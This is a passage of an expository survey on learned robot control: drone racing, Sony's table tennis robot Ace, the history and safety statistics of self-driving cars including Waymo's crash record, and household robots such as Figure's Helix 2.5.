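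Later researchers have worked on some of these limits. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), simulated drones learned by racing each other, with a reward for winning and none for flying fast. They developed racing tactics, and the trained controllers then flew real drones without further training. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), earlier methods for racing around obstacles either fitted one track too closely or trained on so much random variation that they rarely succeeded. They also transferred poorly to new places.

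### One camera in Abu Dhabi

Swift's developers had chosen the hall and could measure everything in it. In April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) entered a competition in Abu Dhabi where the organisers supplied the drones and the track. The organisers banned motion capture at every stage, as well as precise measurement of the track. Each autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor.

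TU Delft's drone won the knockout tournament by beating three human champions in a row. Its fastest official time for two laps through 11 gates was 16.59 seconds. Two of the champions recorded times between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds in their four other heats. In three of those heats the opponent recorded no time, so the pilot may have had no reason to hurry. The official results also list no time for any of the champions in their races against the drone, or for either side in the final. The tournament is therefore good evidence that the drone could win under independent rules, but it doesn't reliably show how much faster the drone was than a champion at full speed.

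Bahnam and colleagues describe several changes from Swift. Their network sends commands directly to the four motors 500 times a second, whereas Swift's commands went through a conventional controller first. To prepare the policy for a real drone, they randomly varied properties of the simulated drone, such as drag and motor response, in each training run, so the policy had to work on many slightly different drones. For most policies, these properties varied by up to 40 or 50% from values measured in flight.

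Kaufmann and colleagues had tried random variation in simulation instead of their own method, and it failed. TU Delft's success suggests that it failed because of how they applied it. TU Delft also had reasons not to rely on an exact model. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), whose researchers originally developed this kind of network for spacecraft, reports that the TU Delft team first trained it to copy mathematically ideal flights. Those flights worked perfectly in simulation but crashed real drones, and better models never fixed the problem.

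The drone's single camera had a flexible mount that shifted after crashes, so the team recalibrated it by comparing where the gates appeared in recorded images with where they should have appeared. When sharp turns overloaded the motion sensor, the drone switched to accelerations predicted by a model of its flight. It once completed the course even though interference had corrupted half its images.

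Faster policies were less reliable. The slowest policy completed 88% of 43 flights, taking about 23 seconds or more each time, while the policy that won the time trial completed 5 of 7. Between rounds of the knockout, the team replaced that policy with a faster retrained version. The drone also could not detect other aircraft, and in a separate race between four autonomous drones it flew into one of the others.

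A human won the next contest, in January 2026, when the pilot Minchan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi by five races to four. Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* reports that the drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the event, ahead of TU Delft's. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim often let the drone lead in the early races, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding race, the drone hit a gate and could not recover. A researcher on the drone's team said that Kim's main advantage was his ability to recover, and that unfamiliar lighting and air disturbed by nearby drones could also cause a loss of control. Swift's developers had reported largely the same weaknesses three years earlier.

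### Ace

A drone can win by flying its own course well, but a table tennis player has to respond to every shot. The ball can travel at more than 20 metres per second and spin more than 160 times per second, and the spin changes its flight and bounce.

Sony's robot Ace, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, is an arm with two sliding joints and six rotating ones. According to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*, nine cameras around the court photograph the ball 200 times a second, and software calculates its position by comparing their views. Three other sensors measure spin by following the ball's printed logo as it turns. These sensors are very fast because they register only changes in brightness, and moving mirrors keep them aimed at the ball.

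Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, has a total delay from sensing to movement of 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players, according to *Inside Project Ace* (2026). A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table, during a human's. Human players therefore have to predict many shots before the opponent hits them, while Ace can wait to see the ball.

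Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation, practising against shots based on recordings of human play. As with Swift, the critic received exact information that the policy did not. Peter Dürr, who led the project, had doubted that this would work on a real robot. The policy learned to combine noisy measurements and anticipate the ball, and it then controlled the real arm without further training. Engineers call this zero-shot transfer, although the simulator already contained detailed models of the arm, ball, table and racket.

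Those models improved as Ace played better opponents. When rallies became faster, Sony's engineers found that the simulator overestimated air resistance on very hard shots. A smash that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality.

In April 2025, Ace played seven opponents under official rules. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that it won three of five matches against elite players, who had over ten years of experience and trained about 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals but won one game. Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) adds that it returned more than 75% of balls at spins up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second. It could also change its stroke when a ball clipped the net, which is rare and hard to simulate.

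Ace then improved quickly. It won one of two matches against professionals in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists Ace's results against eight more professionals, all with current or recent world rankings. Each match was the best of three games.

| Date in 2026 | Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches won by Ace | External umpires |
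|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| 26 February | Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
| 4 March | Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |
| 18 March | Shiomi | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| 18 March | Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
| 25 March | Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| 25 March | Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| 21 April | Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |

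Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The estimate for men looks generous, since Ace won only a third of its matches against a man whose best ranking was 99. Ace may also have benefited from being unfamiliar to all eight players at first. Hirano said she usually wins points by guessing what an opponent expects, which she could not do with a robot. Players might find weaknesses with practice, although Shiomi did no better on her second visit.

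### Sensing, hardware and learned skill

John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, objected that Ace's cameras and motion detection leave a two-eyed human little chance. He told the Associated Press that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques", though he did not want to belittle the achievement. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, replied that a robot could easily win by hitting the ball faster than anyone could return it, but that Sony had kept Ace's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's so that it would have to win through decisions, tactics and skill. *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026) reports both positions.

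The match data support Spranger on power. In 2026 Ace hit the ball about as fast as its professional opponents and with much less spin than they could produce. But Spranger's reply does not address Billingsley's point about sensing. Ace reacts about eleven times as fast as an elite player and measures spin directly. Hirano said that the robot seemed to be there already wherever she placed the ball and that it made no mistakes in steady rallies, which suggests that these advantages help it a great deal.

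Peter Stone, Sony's chief AI scientist, also gives tactics a smaller role than Spranger does. He said that most of the reinforcement learning went into moving the joints and striking the ball, and that tactics and strategy still had room to improve. He also said that no earlier project had such a good robot or such good tracking. It seems that Ace's hardware made expert play possible and that learning produced usable strokes, which Dürr said nobody could program by hand.

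Sony changed many things at once between 2025 and 2026, so the improvement does not show how much each change contributed. It enlarged the networks, added professional shots to the training data and rewarded the policy for moving early. It also fitted stronger motors, removed over 4 kilograms from the robot and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. Sony attributes most of the gain to retraining. A better test would be to delay Ace's measurements enough that it reacted as slowly as a person, then see how often it still won.

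Drone racing offers better evidence on this question. Swift had a delay of 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and its motion sensor measured acceleration, which the pilots could not feel. But its camera took 30 images a second, while theirs took 120. Swift left the start about 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average, only a quarter of the gap between its best race time and the pilots'. It gained more time by taking tighter turns, although its shorter delay may have helped there too.

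In Abu Dhabi, TU Delft's autonomous drone reached about 100 km/h, while *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports a top speed of 43.2 km/h for another team in the main time trial. The autonomous teams used the same supplied drones, so software must account for most of that difference.

Researchers can also deliberately remove a machine's advantages, but they sometimes leave some in place. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) delayed each autonomous drone's start by 50 to 250 milliseconds to match human reactions. However, the drones got their positions from 42 external cameras, so they had better information in flight than the human pilot. External cameras are still common in robot table tennis too. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) describes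 an August 2026 tournament in which humanoid robots had no cameras of their own and relied on ten around the table.

### What a second sport would require

Swift would need a new map and more training even to race on a new track, and its method of correcting the simulator also requires new flights with motion capture. For a sport such as drone football, Swift's developers would have to add a way to detect the ball and other players, since none of the policy's 31 inputs describes either. They would also have to simulate collisions and write a reward for scoring. TU Delft's drone would need the same additions, plus a new way to find its position because its vision system depends on rectangular gates. Bahnam and colleagues note that people adapt to gates of other shapes without training.

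Ace would need even more changes to play badminton. A shuttlecock slows down much faster than a ball and has no bounce to model, so Sony would have to rewrite much of the simulator and record new human shots. Sony would also have to rearrange the cameras, and the arm would have to cover a court instead of one end of a table. The trained policy would probably be of little use, since its strokes depend on Ace's current arm and racket and on how a table tennis ball flies.

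The training method transfers to new tasks much more easily than the trained policies do. Swift and the TU Delft drone used the same standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and Sony gave a critic extra information in GT Sophy, its program for a car racing video game, before doing the same in Ace. In each case, engineers recognised what the two problems had in common and built a new simulator, reward and set of inputs, much as Sammut and Michie adapted a pole-balancing rule to a satellite by hand.

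## Driving on public roads

A car on a public road moves among people who do unexpected things, and nobody can undo a serious crash, whereas drone racers fly a course laid out in advance, and engineers whose policy fails can repair the drone and try again. Driving resembles balancing a pole in that a controller repeatedly turns what it observes into small corrections. By 1995 a machine could steer across a continent with occasional help, but the public could not ride in a car without a driver until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area in Arizona.

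### A network that steered by camera

Most early programs for steering vehicles found the road in an image using rules that engineers had written. Dean Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) described a small neural network that learned to steer a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its input was a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 points, a coarser grid of distances from a laser scanner, and one number indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 numbers fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 steering units. Each steering unit represented one direction, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van steered in the direction whose unit had the highest value.

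Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images with varied positions, lighting and noise. For each image, the correct direction was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. The target value was 1 for that direction's unit, fell to 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 over the next four units on either side, and was 0 for the rest, so training penalised a near miss less than a large error. Training took half an hour and adjusted the network's roughly 37,000 connections to bring its outputs closer to these targets. On new artificial images, the network chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time.

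The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny weather. A conventional vision program from the same university had recently driven the course about as accurately and twice as fast, but it had taken many months to develop.

ALVINN could follow a road and do little else. At a fork, it could favour both branches at once and swing between them. It had no procedure for stopping at obstacles. When Pomerleau replaced the laser readings with a fixed image of an empty scene, the driving did not get noticeably worse, so the network was steering almost entirely by camera.

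*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that a later version learned from a human driver's steering in under five minutes. However, good drivers stay near the centre of the lane, so they provide few examples of recovering from a mistake. A network trained only on their driving would face distribution shift as soon as it drifted sideways. To address this, Pomerleau shifted the recorded images by computer so that the van appeared off-centre, and paired each one with the steering that would bring it back.

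### Across the United States in 1995

In July 1995 Pomerleau and Todd Jochem travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan called Navlab 5, which steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2015). A newer program called RALPH did the steering while the two researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*. RALPH looked for features that ran along the road, such as lane markings. It tried several possible curvatures, used each to straighten the image, and chose the one that made the features straightest.

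Later that year, a German car called VaMP drove more than 1,600 kilometres with both steering and speed under automatic control, according to *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*. It reached 180 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway.

Pomerleau recalled in 2015 that the Navlab team had expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years. This was reasonable if the missing 2% only needed the team to continue what it was doing, but most of it required a different kind of work.

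### The DARPA challenges

DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered prizes for vehicles that could complete a course with nobody on board or steering remotely.

| Year | Course | Vehicles in the final | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert roads and tracks | 15 | 0 | Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, 7.4 miles |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert roads and tracks | 23 | 5 | Stanford's Stanley, 6 hours 54 minutes |
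| 2007 | About 60 miles of streets on a closed air base | 11 | 6 | Carnegie Mellon's Boss, 4 hours 10 minutes |

One of the five finishers in 2005 exceeded the ten-hour limit. Stanley won partly because it could detect drivable ground far ahead. Its laser scanners identified flat ground nearby, and a program learned what that ground looked like in the camera image. The program then searched the image for similar ground beyond the lasers' range, so Stanley could drive faster and still have time to react.

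The desert courses were long but had no traffic, and DARPA gave the teams a list of points marking the route. In the 2007 contest, the robots shared the roads with each other and with dozens of cars driven by people, and they had to merge, park and take turns at junctions. There were still no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, yet the robots from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed. Engineers from both universities later traced the crash partly to each robot's failure to anticipate what the other would do.

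### Why the last few percent took decades

Each kind of hazard is rare, but there are many kinds. If there are 1,000, such as a mattress falling from a lorry, and each occurs once in 10 million miles, a car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. Engineers who make the car handle the ten kinds they have seen will have removed only 1% of the problem. The Navlab trip was too short to reveal most of these hazards.

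Unlike pole balancing, driving depends on other people's intentions, which are also hard to measure. A camera can show that a child is standing between two parked cars, but the right speed depends on whether the child is about to run. Drivers signal some intentions by edging forward or making eye contact, and they change their plans in response to what the car does.

Developers also cannot learn from serious mistakes by making thousands of them. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes. Simulation helps, but engineers can only simulate situations they have thought of or recorded.

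### Three ways to measure driving

The share of distance driven automatically does not show how difficult the remaining distance was or what would have happened without help. Navlab's 98% also counted only steering, while a person worked the pedals. If a car needs a person for one mile in every 1,000, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year still has to take over for 12 of them, and may not know in advance which ones.

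Miles between interventions measures how often a person has to take over. California collects these figures from companies that test with a driver on board. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported 21 interventions in about 629,000 miles in 2020, or one per 30,000 miles. But companies have some freedom to decide what counts as an intervention. In 2018 Apple reported about one per mile when it counted nearly all of them, then about one per 2,000 miles after it began counting only the important ones. A company can also raise its figure by testing on quiet roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. A time horizon for driving based on these figures has the same flaws.

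The number of crashes per million miles measures harm more directly and can be compared with human drivers' rate, but only if the same kinds of crashes are counted for both. Human drivers often do not report minor crashes to the police, while US rules long required self-driving companies to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues, who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, read the descriptions of reported crashes from 2021 to 2024 to judge whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one.

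Whether Waymo's cars appear to crash more or less often than human drivers can depend on which crashes are counted. With no driver on board, the cars had 372 reported crashes over about 50 million miles on public roads. Counting them all gives 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged only 64 serious enough to count, which gives 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate. Their judgement was subjective, but they included every "maybe" among the 64, which raises Waymo's rate.

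Raw crash totals are misleading because they don't account for miles driven. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Deaths are the most important outcome, but they are the slowest to measure because human drivers travel very far between fatal crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no worse than human drivers.

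In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. For a car with that rate, the probability of driving one mile without a death is

R = 1 − 1.09 / 100,000,000 = 0.9999999891

The probability of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be so large that a car with the human rate would get that far without a death only 5% of the time:

Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln R = −2.996 / −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

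Average human driving would lead to about three deaths over 275 million miles. When the expected number is three, the probability of seeing none by luck is about 5%.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same reasoning, one death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate equaled the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and about 96 people would die during the test. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free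 miles would be enough for the equivalent test.

RAND's test requires 275 million miles of driving without a death, whoever is at fault. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but reaching 275 million will not complete the test, because in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software and covers city streets, while RAND's death rate for human drivers covers every kind of road in the country.

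Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million Waymo miles in the study, so the absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's record there is weak evidence. For 271 million miles, the expected number is about six, so a published count would now be informative, even if not conclusive.

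### Waymo's crash record

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo also carries passengers in other cities, including Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Other companies do not publish their full driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable crash rates for them.

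Waymo publishes the following comparison for its 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The top row means that Waymo's cars were in about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have been in about 58. All three rows include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

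The human baseline is the most debatable part of the comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which raises its figure by nearly half. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the wider urban area. Waymo's choices are defensible, but they make its advantage look larger. Even in a deliberately harsh comparison with the lower human figure, Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47% lower.

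Empty cars could also distort the comparison. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so there is nobody inside to injure. This cannot explain most of the result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that deployed an airbag also fell by 82%.

Together, the company's data and the IIHS study are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the city streets they serve. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted people, so the evidence does not show that the cars are better than a careful, sober driver. The evidence also does not cover freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison.

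### Failures that crash rates miss

Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading children on an undivided road. Waymo's cars illegally passed such buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and a software recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

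NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes a later case on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody crashed, so Waymo's crash rate does not include the incident.

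In November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall update had failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

California barred Waymo from its freeways the same month, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. State officials said three of its cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes but was still working on a repair. A second recall concerned police directing traffic by hand. In one case, a Waymo followed an officer's directions,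 but something then blocked its view of the officer, and it crashed. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

A January 2026 crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how hard it is to judge whether a self-driving car failed to anticipate a hazard. A Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. Investigators initially found that the car had detected the child and braked hard before the impact, and found no evidence of speeding, according to Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026). It is unclear whether a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing the school, before any child was in the way.

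### How bounded is a driverless taxi's task?

Engineers classify Waymo's cars as Level 4, meaning they do all the driving but only in specified areas and conditions. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere a person can, do not yet exist, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The service area makes the task easier by excluding certain roads and weather. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has much snow, for example. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance. A detailed map supplies the permanent layout, such as lanes and traffic lights, so the car mainly has to detect what is moving or has changed.

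These limits determine where the car drives but not what happens there. A map cannot show a lane closure that began an hour ago, and a service area still contains children, police officers and careless drivers. The failures of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved temporary arrangements and people's signals, which the designers could not specify in advance. Driving within a service area is therefore more bounded than driving in general but much less bounded than a drone race. Waymo's low injury rates in five urban areas also show that its system transfers between places better than Swift, the champion racing drone, which needed further training for each new track.

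Remote assistance is harder to assess. Assistants answer questions while the car drives, but their answers can determine what the car does, as in the school bus case. A car that asks for help once a month handles nearly all unusual situations itself, but if it asks several times a day, people still do part of the work that the missing 2% required in 1995. In 2026 Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say.

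## Household robots and general models that control robot arms

Unlike a driverless taxi, which works from a detailed map of its service area, a household robot usually has to work in rooms that no engineer has surveyed, where beds differ in height and toys are in different places each day. Most people can make a bed in a stranger's house without thinking about it. In 2026, a humanoid robot succeeded in 94 of 140 attempts to make a bed in homes that were new to it.

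### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky made similar observations in the same decade, and the pattern became known as Moravec's paradox. Many early AI researchers had assumed that vision and common sense would soon follow because their programs could already solve algebra problems and play chess.

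Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People see and move without conscious effort, so they don't notice how much processing is involved. Reasoning feels hard because humans are new to it and not very good at it.

Moravec's paradox helps explain why people misjudge the difficulty of everyday skills, but it is less useful for predicting which skills machines will acquire first. Recognising objects is an ancient ability, yet a program outperformed a practised human annotator on ImageNet in 2015, four years before any language model did well on the Winograd schemas. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and has no predictive power.

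Robots may also lag behind language models because they have less data to learn from. Language models learn from the enormous amount of reasoning that people have written down, but until recently hardly anyone had recorded the movements involved in tidying a room. If the lack of data is the main obstacle, training robots on recordings of people doing ordinary things should make them much better, and researchers can test this.

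In 2026 the paradox partly holds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3% on graduate-level science questions in February, and seven months later a leading humanoid robot failed 60% of its attempts to put away a roomful of toys. But the racing drone Swift and the table tennis robot Ace had already beaten expert humans at tasks that depend on fast perception and precise movement. Their engineers knew the track or the table in advance and could simulate it. Machines now have more trouble with unfamiliar objects and places than with movement itself.

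### Models that turn images into movements

Many recent household robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recordings of people steering robots by remote control. *Helix*, from the humanoid robot company Figure AI, describes a design in which a large, slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, and a small, fast one sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

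An experiment by the robotics company Physical Intelligence suggests which kinds of training data help such a model in new situations. Its π0.5 model, from April 2025, learned from about 400 hours of recordings of the robot type used in the tests, plus data from stationary robots in many other homes, data from other types of robot, and images and text from the web. The company then retrained the model without some of this data. In tests that went beyond the training data, the full model followed 94% of instructions, compared with 80% without the web data and 33% without the data from other homes. In tests close to the training data, removing the web data barely changed the success rate (82% instead of 83%).

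### Helix 2.5 in thirty rented homes

Robot companies have often published videos without saying how many attempts each one took. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* made this complaint about Figure's previous model, Helix 02, which unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions.

Figure gave full counts for its next model, Helix 2.5. On 17 September 2026, its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were working there "without any new training". He linked to the company's report, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, in which the robot attempted three tasks 140 times each.

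| Task | What counted as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Pillows in place, duvet pulled up and flat | 94 | 67% |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 | 40% |
| All three | | 237 of 420 | 56% |

There was no partial credit. An attempt also failed if a person had to step in for safety or if time ran out.

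The "zero-shot" test measured whether the robot could do a known chore in a new place, not whether it could work out a new chore. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a summary of the report by Tencent's technology news service, Figure had trained the robot on all three tasks with recordings made elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of these objects appeared in the task recordings, and that the robot used each home's own furniture.

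Figure also tested a control model with the same design and task recordings as Helix 2.5. The only difference was that Helix 2.5 had first learned from Index, a collection of videos of people doing everyday activities, while the control started from random settings. The control succeeded in 9% of attempts. Figure's *Introducing Index* says contributors had uploaded over 16 million videos, and 30 minutes of new footage was arriving every second.

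The jump from 9% to 56% is strong evidence that the videos helped, and it fits the idea that missing data explains much of Moravec's paradox. It is weaker evidence that the robot drew on unrelated activities. Figure reports that none of the three tasks made up more than 1.9% of Index, but Index is so large that the robot may still have seen a great deal of towel folding. Index takes in 30 minutes of video per second, or 4.9 years of footage per day, and 1.9% of that is about 34 days.

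The company ran the test itself and chose the homes. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site GeekPark, says the footage still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Rented homes may also lack the charging cables and stray Lego found in homes with children. The robot's success in every home, which Adcock stressed, adds little. If Figure spread the attempts evenly, each home had 14. Even the control model, with a 9% success rate, would then be expected to succeed at least once in nearly three-quarters of the homes.

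The robot was slow at some chores. In the published videos, it tidied one room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes on four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

### Is 56% generalisation?

Two people in the industry immediately criticised the result. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and that Figure's robot fails nearly half the time. Sunday's model had succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts to fold clothes, or 99.1%. 极客公园 warns against comparing the two success rates directly, since Sunday counted single garments and Figure counted sets of four towels.

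If each towel is an independent chance to fail, a 62% success rate for four towels means roughly 89% per towel. On the same assumption, 40% for a set of 14 toys means roughly 94% per toy. Figure's strict scoring therefore understates how well the robot handles each item. Zhao's point still holds, because 99.1% per item would give 96% for a set of four.

Nikolai Ensslen, a former head of the motion-control company Synapticon, went further and said the numbers were proof that robots trained by imitation cannot generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time in a new place. This doesn't distinguish between a robot that fails because the home is unfamiliar and one that fails because folding four towels is hard for it anywhere. To separate the two, Figure would have to run the same model in the places where it recorded its training data and compare the results.

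Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 model trained on recordings made at the test location. Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate in the 30 new homes with half as much task data. Since the model trained on the test location failed about as often, unfamiliar surroundings are probably not the main cause of the failures. However, the models differ in other ways, and only Helix 02 started from a network trained on images and text.

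Figure expects more data to raise the success rate. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index video, with the largest set eight times the size of the smallest. The models' error in predicting the robot's next movement fell so regularly that Figure could forecast the largest model's error from the smaller ones, missing by 0.54% of the total change. NVIDIA found an equally regular relationship between the amount of human data and prediction error, and its robots also completed more of their tasks as the data grew.

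These curves do not show how much video the robot would need to reach 90% or 99%. Figure's curve measures prediction error, and for complete chores the company reports only two results, 9% without the videos and 56% with them. On NVIDIA's curve, each doubling of the data reduces the error by about the same amount, so each further reduction of that size requires twice as much additional footage as the last.

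### How a general model steers an arm

Helix 2.5 was built for robots, but during 2026 several research groups also tested whether general models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could control a robot directly. Earlier systems had used language models to plan a task and relied on ready-made skills or a separate robot model for the movements. According to 极客公园, GPT-6 changed what some engineers expect of a robot, because it could attempt a task it had not been trained for, look at the result and correct itself.

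Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, tested six general models on a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper. Each turn goes as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction, two small camera images (one from a fixed camera and one from the arm's wrist) and 12 numbers that give the hand's position, its orientation and the state of the gripper. It does not say where the objects are.
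2. The model replies with a target for the hand, as x, y and z coordinates in metres, along with any change of orientation and whether the gripper should be open or closed. It also writes a sentence or two on what it sees and why it chose this movement.
3. Ordinary software draws a straight line from the hand's present position to the target and divides it into short steps, 20 for each second of movement.
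4. A conventional controller moves the joints so that the hand follows the line.
5. The harness sends new images and numbers, and the model chooses the next target.

For example, to put a can in a basket, the model might specify a point above the can, then a point level with it, close the gripper, and lift the hand a few centimetres to check whether the can rises with it. The researchers suggested that last check in their instructions, which gave the model the same eight pieces of advice for every task but no demonstrations.

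Researchers can also vary how directly a model controls a robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested control ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions, on bodies that included a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot.

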